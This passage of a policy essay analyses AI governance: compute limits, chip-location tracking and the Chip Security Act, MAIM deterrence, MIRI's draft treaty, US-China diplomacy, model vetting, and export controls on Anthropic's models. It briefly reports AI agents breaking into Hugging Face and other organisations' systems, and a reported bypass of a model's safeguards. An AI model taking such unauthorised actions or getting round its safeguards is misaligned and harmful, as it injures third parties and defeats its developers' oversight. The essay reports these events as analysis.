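- **Compute shares.** Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable. Publication discourages cheating, because a company that did capabilities research with the safety share would be giving the results to its competitors.
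- **Older models.** Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could take part in AI research. If a developer could make no progress without its newest model, a single wait of this kind would use up more than a six-month lead.
- **A risk ceiling.** Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a monthly maximum.

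In the Project's example of a risk ceiling, the race with China limits how far a policy designed to prevent extinction can reduce the risk. The Project supposes that development at full speed would carry a 75% chance that AI permanently takes over. The ceiling would lower that chance to about 40%, the lowest the Project thinks the United States could reach in this example while staying ahead of China. For three frontier companies, that means an average risk of about 1% each per month, which adds up to 40% after about 17 months. The numbers are illustrative, and the Project calls such a ceiling "enormously high". It suggests tightening the limit if China adopts similar rules and relaxing it if China speeds up.

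## Can tools built to deny chips to a rival also support an agreement with it?

The United States could slow its own developers much further if it could be sure that China was slowing down too. Neither government currently has a reliable way to check on the other. But American officials and Nvidia are building tools to locate advanced chips, in order to keep the chips out of China. Inspectors enforcing a joint limit on AI training would need the same information. They would also need tools that both governments trust, and the Chinese government has little reason to trust tools built to deny it chips.

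### How a chip shows where it is

A location check starts with a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The signature identifies the chip. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply.

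The delay in a chip's reply to a server limits how far away the chip can be. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres from the server. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 750 kilometres. A chip that answers a server in Singapore this quickly can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. Checks from several servers narrow the area further.

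An operator can delay a chip's reply, but this only makes the chip look farther from the server. To make a smuggled chip look closer, someone would have to extract its key and put it into a device near the server, so the method depends on how well the chip resists tampering. A late reply doesn't prove that anyone has moved the chip, since the network may be busy. A chip that stays offline sends no reply.

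Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Washington's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centres in the same city.

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the tool, so that they can show the Commerce Department which chips they have and where. Nvidia gave no start date. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool combines server data with communication delays.

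TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program on each server that reads the data and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. On the two newest generations of chips, the program can also provide signed proof that the parts are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about a sixth of the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November. TecnoAndroid points out that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it.

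### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking a condition of export. It is one of the three chip bills set to go into the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In early December 2026, Eastland expected the defence act's final text within days. Huizenga (2026) proposed an earlier version of the bill to the House in June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. That version shows how the tracking system would work, though the final wording may differ.

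Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have a year to require that every advanced data-centre chip sent abroad has a "chip security mechanism", which must reliably show whether anyone has diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo. The department could choose among several kinds and vary them by region or company:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
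- location checks through a trusted landmark server
- any other method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The original bill, introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, was stricter. It gave the department only 180 days and required location verification for every covered chip. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A House committee still approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 that month, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*.

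Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful about chip tracking in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said the company's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account. CSET had concluded in September that signals from the chip were also the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026).

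The bill gained support in November because of a spying scandal. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces the push for tighter controls to a New York Times report about a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for chip smuggling. The newspaper wrote that US intelligence officials considered her a Chinese asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded, The Korea Times reports. The June text shows that members of Congress were thinking about smuggling and espionage. It also calls for yearly Pentagon reports on how the Chinese military's missile force uses AI.

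Some people who worry about extinction think the Chip Security Act could still help with a later treaty. The June text allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who is planning to join a march against AI extinction, says this record should be compulsory because it could help inspectors verify an agreement. She also wants inspections at random or very short notice, since an operator who knows the date can move chips beforehand. She says her post isn't deeply researched, but both points are sound.

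The record would have large gaps, however. The June text exempts all chips inside the United States, where the leading developers have most of theirs. The record also wouldn't cover chips that Huawei makes, and smugglers would try to keep theirs out of it. It would be most complete for law-abiding data centres in third countries. That would help find the clusters Chinese companies rent in places like Malaysia, but an agreement between the United States and China would mainly have to limit what happens in those two countries.

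### What inspectors would need to verify a training limit

To verify a limit on training, inspectors need to know how many advanced chips each country has, what those chips are computing, and that nobody has tampered with the evidence. The Chip Security Act would help inspectors count chips, but it wouldn't show what the chips are computing.

Governments could check a loose limit on training runs with fairly crude tools, but a strict limit requires an almost perfect inventory of chips. Suppose a country has a million H100s and inspectors miss 1% of them. Running at 40% of their peak speed, those 10,000 chips could in 90 days complete a training run about 30 times larger than MIRI's draft agreement would allow. They would need more than nine months to reach California's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

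Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to improve the count. Sellers would need a licence that names each chip's recipient, and owners would report every resale or move. Tamper-evident cameras would show that chips were still in place, and inspectors would confirm that obsolete ones were destroyed rather than resold. *Superintelligence Strategy* also claims that satellites can easily spot undeclared data centres. That is plausible for the largest sites, but a few hundred chips would fit in an ordinary building.

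The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one, so inspectors can't tell from an inventory whether a country is keeping to the limit. Each chip could save a digital fingerprint of its work at random moments. The operator would later hand over records of its declared jobs, and inspectors would rerun small parts of them on their own machines to see if the fingerprints match. Another method would be to restrict the connections between groups of chips, because training a large model requires them to exchange far more data than answering customers' questions does. No government has used either method to verify an agreement.

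Inspectors wouldn't have to watch every chip all the time. If a forbidden training run takes up 5% of a data centre's working time, and each check shows what the chips are doing at that moment, ten checks at random times have a 40% chance of catching it and 60 checks have a 95% chance. If the operator knows when the checks will happen, all 60 might miss it.

Inspections could also expose trade secrets or military work. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that an AI system examine the code on site and report only whether the facility is building a dangerous new model. They call this speculative. Both governments would have to trust the AI system's judgement, even though they would be making the agreement partly because people doubt that such systems can be trusted.

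### Tracking for one government or for two

An agency that hunts smugglers can keep some of its methods secret, so that smugglers don't know what will give them away. But a government that accepts limits on its own AI will want to examine any monitoring device in its data centres, to make sure that the device can't be used to steal secrets and that the other side can't fake a violation. The other side will want proof that nobody has altered the device since that examination. These demands would change most parts of the device's design.

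| Feature | To stop smuggling | To verify a shared limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | American chips abroad | Advanced chips in both countries, whoever made them |
| Who receives the data | Nvidia and the US government | Both governments, or inspectors whom both accept |
| Openness | Some methods can stay secret | Each side can examine the hardware and software |
| Precision | The right country is often enough | The right building, with an exact count |
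| Violation | A chip is in the wrong place | A chip is doing forbidden work |

Fleet Intelligence partly meets the requirement for openness. Anyone can read the code that runs on the servers, but the results go to a service that an American company controls. China has already objected to less than this. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

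Foster's next proposal would probably widen the gap. Infobae reports that he plans a bill in 2027 requiring each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting. The June version of the Chip Security Act rules out any requirement for a kill switch. A licence check would make smuggled chips much less useful, which the current bill can't do. It would also let Washington shut down data centres in other countries, which Beijing could hardly accept in an agreement between equals. Both governments might accept a version that required approval from each, but then neither could use it to deny chips to the other.

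Chip-tracking tools suit an agreement best when both governments use them to monitor third parties. The United States and China would each want to keep large numbers of chips away from terrorists, and if they agreed to limit AI training, they would also have to stop companies from moving the work to a country outside the agreement. They could share a registry of chips in third countries with much less fear of revealing their own secrets.

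### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a three-part policy meant to serve both goals. First, states deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI. This is the most original part, and Hendrycks and colleagues call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Second, states jointly keep chips and dangerous models from rogue actors, relying heavily on chip tracking. Third, each state strengthens its own economy and military, partly by making AI chips at home.

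The argument runs as follows:

1. If one state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, it could use it to dominate every other state. If it loses control, everyone may die. A rival's survival is in danger either way.
2. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.
3. They also have the means. Spies can read a company's internal messages by hacking an office chat program or a phone. Insiders or hackers can quietly spoil a training run, and a state can attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, or fire missiles at it.
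4. Defence is too difficult. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in.
5. Each state expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt at dominance, so it doesn't make one.

If this works, governments don't have to agree about which danger is worse. An American official who fears only Chinese power and another who fears only loss of control would both want to stop a Chinese superintelligence project. Chinese officials would have the same reasons to stop an American one. Hendrycks and colleagues think the resulting stalemate would delay superintelligence without long treaty negotiations, and that a similar stalemate already exists.

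Their strategy rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the pause, and because a treaty without verification and the threat of force would be "toothless". They still hope for inspections, and expect the danger of sabotage to make governments accept them. Inspections would let a state show that its data centres only serve customers, which gives its rivals less reason to attack.

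The comparison with nuclear weapons has an important weakness. A nuclear attack is obvious, and retaliation comes afterwards. MAIM requires a state to recognise a dangerous research project and stop it before it is finished, although much of the evidence is hidden inside a company's computers.

### Would a state notice in time, and what would happen next?

Satellite images can show how much power a data centre uses, but not whether its chips are serving customers or automating AI research, and spies may find out too late. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, fully automated research compresses ten years of progress into one. If a rival took two months to confirm what was happening, the project would make 20 months' worth of normal progress in that time. They reply that espionage is fairly easy and that inspections could supplement it. But they also want companies to protect their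 models much better against theft, and security that keeps out terrorists' hackers will probably hinder foreign intelligence services too. Better security would therefore make MAIM more dependent on inspections.

Sabotage might also delay a project only briefly. Developers can keep copies of their code and weights in several places, so destroying a data centre doesn't erase what they have learned. A state could attack again, but each attack would make its hostility harder to hide. This objection matters less if the threat of sabotage deters states from starting a project, but it becomes serious if a government believes it could recover from one attack before its rival can launch the next.

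An attack could lead to war, particularly if it killed people or hit a country with nuclear weapons. To reduce this risk, the strategy proposes that governments announce in advance which responses they consider more and less severe, from spying, to secret sabotage, to open cyberattacks, to missiles. They would also put large data centres far from cities and develop more ways to interfere with AI projects without physical force. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so the victim of a secret attack might not realise it had been attacked. But the possibility of secret attacks could also lead a country to blame a rival for a failure that nobody caused.

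MAIM also has no obvious red line. Under the strategy, AI may help with research, but AI research without any human involvement is unacceptable. Developers are moving from one towards the other in small steps, and no single step looks like an act of aggression. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the risk of catastrophe near three in a million, the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set for the risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could calculate that risk, but no one can do the same for an AI project, and Chinese and American officials' estimates might easily differ by a factor of a thousand. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining such thresholds among the problems that have no tidy solution.

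The best answer MAIM's proponents give to most of these objections is more communication between rivals. Governments would explain what they consider dangerous, let inspectors visit, and agree not to build data centres that are invulnerable to attack, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. With these additions, MAIM starts to resemble an arms-control agreement backed by a threat.

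### MIRI's draft agreement

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would require members to move clusters larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared data centres where inspectors could monitor them. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and check how owners use them. Some dangerous work requires few chips, so members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify. Whistleblowers and interviews with researchers would help uncover banned research.

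Like MAIM, MIRI's draft doesn't rely on goodwill. If a country refused to stop a dangerous project, the others could impose sanctions, sabotage the project and, as a last resort, use military force. These are largely the methods Hendrycks and colleagues describe. But the draft would define violations in advance and give members shared evidence, while under MAIM each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. Shared rules should make a mistaken attack less likely, although a powerful member could still ignore them.

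The two plans also differ greatly in how much competition they allow. Under MAIM, states can keep improving their AI and race for economic and military strength, as long as they don't appear to be seeking dominance. A national-security official could accept this much more readily than MIRI's limits. It looks dangerous to people worried about extinction, because every developer would be working close to a threshold that nobody has clearly defined. MIRI's draft keeps everyone well below that threshold, but it asks the United States to give up most of its advantage and open its data centres to inspectors whom China trusts.

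### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The governments have committed to much less. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, and the White House said they would both use the term "super intelligence" for the technology (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Such a channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would make MAIM safer. It doesn't limit either side's AI or give either government access to the other's data centres.

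Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in China's state-run Global Times, reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI "always" under human control. Bessent described a narrower agreement on military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Neither government could check compliance with that agreement by tracking chips, since the same chip can run a weapon that waits for a human decision or one that doesn't.

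Xi's language is closer to the existential-risk framing than Trump's is. At the summit of Pacific leaders that week, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A verified limit on training would need at least a joint rule between the two largest AI powers. Trump might accept a bargain with Xi he would reject from an international body, but he has shown no sign of wanting one that slows American companies.

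Xi's words also commit China to little. China is behind, so it would lose less than the United States if both countries stopped, and Beijing has not publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. If Chinese officials share the Global Times' suspicion of Amodei's pacing proposal, they may support AI safety in general and still reject most American plans for it.

### Do chip controls bring China to the table?

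The United States could offer to relax its chip controls if China accepted verified limits on AI. This would work only if China trusted the United States to relax the controls and valued the chips more than whatever it gave up.

The controls haven't driven China away from talks. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead on the day the November rule came into force, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. But there is little sign that the controls have won any concessions on AI. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that Beijing's official account of the meeting didn't mention chip controls. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in the same article, thinks China's aim is "to keep dragging things out and keep talking".

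He Weiwen, of a Chinese think tank, told the Global Times that Washington should take concrete steps to remove the "negative factors" it had introduced. He was asking for relief from the controls to improve relations, and offered no limit on AI in exchange. Beijing already limits imports of H200s, so an offer of older chips may be worth less to it than Washington thinks, and Blackwell chips would be more tempting.

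The United States could also trade looser chip controls for other things it wants from China. It wants China to buy more farm goods and ease its restrictions on rare earths, minerals that many industries depend on. China has met only a fraction of its commitments to buy farm goods other than soybeans, and its rare-earth shipments are still far below their earlier level. If Trump relaxed chip controls in return for progress on these, he would have less to offer for inspections of data centres. An official protecting American industry might think that a good deal, but someone worried about extinction would think it wasted one of the few offers that might persuade China to accept limits.

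The AI OVERWATCH Act would make bargaining harder for at least 18 months, because the president couldn't offer China Blackwell-class chips while barred from permitting their sale. But a ban in law would convince Beijing that it can't simply wait for Trump to change his mind, as he did with the H20. Congress could keep that benefit and still give the president something to offer by letting him lift the ban early if China accepted verified limits on training.

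The Chip Security Act already contains a modest version of this idea. Under the June text, the Commerce Department would recommend where the government could loosen export controls for chips that have security mechanisms. The provision is meant for friendly countries, but the United States could similarly offer China advanced chips for data centres that joint inspectors monitor. If the inspectors could reliably tell training from ordinary use, people worried about extinction might accept the deal, because China could use the extra chips to run existing models but not to secretly train a more dangerous one. Most national-security officials would still object, because running existing models on a million more chips would strengthen China's economy and armed forces.

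## Who should get access to a dangerous model before and after release?

Limits on training don't affect models that already exist, but governments can still regulate who uses them. Most leading American developers keep a model's weights on their own computers and let customers send it requests over the internet. They can therefore refuse a customer, block certain requests or switch the model off, but they lose these powers if they publish the weights. Access rules can apply before or after release, and can cover the developer's own staff and the government as well as customers.

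### Voluntary vetting for up to 30 days

President Trump set up a procedure for vetting new models on 2 June 2026, in an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. A developer that takes part goes through these steps:

1. It asks whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American military networks, decides on the basis of classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
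2. If the model counts, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Public release normally comes after these stages. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the 30 days come before the partner stage, so the public may have to wait more than a month.

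Developers can skip the whole procedure, and the order says that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Even so, Trump had postponed signing a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. A review of any of these lengths would probably have little effect on that lead, because the developer can keep using the model for its own research in the meantime.

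The procedure is well suited to preventing misuse. A model that can break into a hospital's computers is dangerous in the hands of a criminal or a foreign spy, and partners who get early access can fix some of the weaknesses it would exploit. People concerned with either national security or existential risk could support that. But the tests cover only hacking, so the procedure doesn't apply to a model that could help design a pathogen, or one that resists its developer's attempts to control it, unless that model is also good at hacking.

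The NSA has the expertise to judge hacking tools, but it also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it might want to use the models it tests. The order mentions limits on what the government may do with a model during the review but doesn't specify them.

Outsiders can't check how the testing framework works. The White House said it finished the details by its August deadline, but The Next Web reports that it has classified the tests and the threshold that determines which models are covered. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only companies that might take part would see the document. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the most important technology in the world needs better than "secret, voluntary rules". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that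 the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, since they could help attackers. It is harder to see why the government should hide how long its reviews last or which models it has reviewed, because without that information outsiders can't tell whether a developer skipped the review.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

A week after the order, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government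 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Three days later, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, the letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, with criminal and civil penalties for violations. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans.

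Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction in his letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, cite press reports that an American company had warned senior officials that the method gave access to the model's full hacking abilities. If those reports were true, anyone with a Fable 5 account could have had something close to Mythos 5.

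Anthropic denied this and objected to the directive on several grounds:

- **Evidence.** By the time of its first statement, the company had received only a verbal account of the problem, with no details in the letter.
- **Severity.** Anthropic later tested weaker models, including a Chinese one, Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could do everything that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do.
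- **Standard.** No developer can yet make safeguards that nobody can get around. If one narrow weakness were enough to recall a model, Anthropic argued, developers could hardly release any new frontier models.
- **Procedure.** The company thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair rules.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a product to sell. The government has not published its own assessment, so outsiders can't tell how serious the weakness was. Anthropic does report that the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

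On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Four days later the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back online on 1 July. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" and to strengthen American leadership in AI. Anthropic promised the government more early access to its models, quick warnings about serious weaknesses and computing power for its tests. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*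 (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

The letter also gave other developers a strong reason to cooperate with voluntary requests, because they had just watched Anthropic lose its best product overnight. On 26 June, before the procedure in the executive order existed, another company announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mondaq doesn't name the company, but it was probably OpenAI, since Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July.

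### Did the Commerce Department have the power to do this?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets his department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

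According to the Mayer Brown lawyers, the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The abandoned Diffusion Rule covered only model weights. The letter also treated a customer's use of a model over the internet as an export, although officials had advised companies in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software wasn't an export. The November rule on rented chips raises a similar doubt. The provision on military intelligence is a particularly odd basis for the letter, because it concerns a short list of countries and Lutnick applied it to all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has asked a court to strike down the directive.

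The National Law Review calls it the first known use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model. Its note for businesses shows that such a rule is hard to follow because many companies use software that automatically passes requests to an AI model. If a foreign contractor in Texas used a coding tool that called Fable 5 in the background, the contractor's client might have needed a licence without knowing it.

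### Nationality or capability

The reported problem was a weakness in a model's safeguards, but the government responded by restricting users according to nationality. It could have based access on the model's capability and safeguards instead. Under such a rule, anyone may use a model whose safeguards pass an agreed test, but only vetted people may use a version with weaker safeguards. The table compares that rule with what Lutnick's first letter formally allowed before Anthropic shut the models down.

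| User | Letter of 12 June | Rule based on capability and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese intelligence officer | Needs a licence for either model | Fable 5 if its safeguards pass the test, but not Mythos 5 |
| An American criminal | Fable 5, even if its safeguards have failed | Fable 5 if its safeguards pass the test, but not Mythos 5 |
| A Canadian safety researcher at Anthropic in San Francisco, on a work visa | Needs a licence for either model | Both, after vetting |
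| Britain's AI Security Institute | Needs a licence for either model | Both, after vetting |
| An American engineer at Anthropic | Both | Both, after vetting |

Nationality does give officials some useful information about adversaries. A foreign intelligence service has the money and skill to break safeguards that would stop an ordinary criminal. Chinese developers can also use distillation to learn from a model's harmless answers, and safeguards against hacking don't prevent that. So someone who wants to protect the American lead could reasonably keep Chinese companies away from even a very well-protected model. But Lutnick's first letter treated Canadians the same as Chinese officers, and a foreign spy could have got around it by hiring an American.

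The letter did much less about misuse by anyone else. If Fable 5's safeguards really had failed, it would have left a dangerous hacking tool available to American criminals. But Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American, so it shut everyone out until it had improved the safeguards. In practice, the nationality rule therefore had nearly the same effect as a capability rule. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality reliably, it could have kept serving Americans throughout.

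The rule was hardest on people who make models safer. A Canadian who had helped build Fable 5's safeguards would have needed a licence to test the repair, while an American colleague in advertising would not. Foreign testers such as Britain's institute would also have needed one. From 26 to 30 June, the second letter let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but they still needed a licence for Fable 5.

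Officials are right to worry about insiders, since a foreign government can pressure an employee through relatives at home. They could vet anyone who needs access to the least protected models. This would also cover Americans, who can take bribes too, and safety teams would lose far fewer people than if foreign nationals were excluded.

By the end of June the government was moving towards the other criterion. It exempted foreign employees of partners it trusted, and it lifted the controls after Anthropic had improved the safeguards. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun to draft a scale for judging how serious a weakness is. It would score four things:

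- how much the weakness lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easy it is to find out about

None of these points depends on the user's country. By Anthropic's account, the weakness in Fable 5 would score very low on the first point, because a user could get the same help from Kimi K2.7. If so, the letter denied foreigners only help that they could get from a Chinese developer. However, the scale is still a draft, and the companies writing it would lose money whenever a weakness scored highly, so a government that relied on it would need to do some of the scoring itself.

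The trusted partners who regained Mythos 5 on 26 June were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Partners in other countries had to wait while Anthropic negotiated with the government on their behalf. An official responsible for American security would put American power stations first, but someone worried about a global catastrophe would give the same head start to a French power station that runs the same software. The executive order reduces this difference a little by creating a clearinghouse to share repairs for software flaws. These repairs protect users in every country, provided the American partners report the flaws they find.

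### Use inside the company

The government's review under the executive order comes before a developer shares its model with partners, but by then the company's own staff may have been using the model for months. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal OpenAI model, so a review tied to release would have come too late or not at all. Forlini notes that Anthropic later confirmed its models had also broken into other organisations' systems on three occasions.

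Developers could lose control of a model before it reaches the public. New models run inside the company first, so an unexpected ability will show up there. The company may switch off the classifiers that screen customers' requests, because researchers have to see what a model can do without them. Unlike a customer's chatbot, internal agents may also have access to the company's code and computers, and perhaps to the systems that train the next model.

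An official concerned mainly with adversaries has less reason to interfere at this stage. As long as nobody steals the model, a foreign government can't use it, and every week of internal research extends the lead. The Hugging Face attack weakens that reasoning somewhat, because the victim was a company with no part in the test.

Lutnick's directive applied inside Anthropic, but it only removed foreigners. The model could have kept running there with no new limits on what it could do and fewer people to monitor it.

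Other rules and proposals address internal use directly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to cover it in their safety plans and to send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risk they see in it. The EU's AI Act is less clear. It excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, but the European Commission expects developers of the largest models to assess risks throughout development. Amodei's proposed law would go furthest, placing evaluators inside each company and letting the government stop internal use.

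The signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 promised to monitor their models during training as well as after release and to prevent the models from gaining access to systems in unintended ways, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December the companies met officials and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that breaks such a public promise, which would give a voluntary document some legal force. It also objects that the accord leaves open when the government may step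 in and what it could then do, a reasonable complaint after the events of June.

The executive order lets developers ask about models that are still under development, so the government could close part of the gap by starting its 30 days of access when a company first uses a new model internally. This small procedural change would barely burden the company, which could keep using the model. Officials would learn earlier what an enemy could steal, and people worried about loss of control would have someone outside the company examining the model during the riskiest period. Both sides could support that, even if they still disagreed about whether the government should be able to order a halt.

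### When the state is the user

Access rules often exempt the state. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private contractor operates them. The Act applies again if such a system is used for something else, such as ordinary policing. Governments insisted on keeping national security under their own control, so the exemption makes sense from their point of view. It is harder to defend if the worry is losing control of AI, because an army may arm an AI system and will probably keep any accident secret.

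In the United States, limits on military use have come mainly from developers' contracts. This reliance on contracts led to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company had loosened its usual terms for national-security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

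Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials in January 2026 to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the wording, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label that NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* says the government has traditionally used for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

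The Pentagon's main argument was that its forces can't depend on a supplier that might withhold a tool. In its memorandum on the decision, it pointed out that Anthropic could change a model's safeguards and weights, and described an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports link this to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Officials took the incident as a sign that the company might disable its software, while Anthropic suggested that they had misunderstood. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

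Amodei agreed that the military must make operational decisions. He said the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that today's AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic also told the court that it had no hidden way to switch Claude off.

The courts have disagreed. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the evidence for the government's actions "slim". Those actions included ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banning defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

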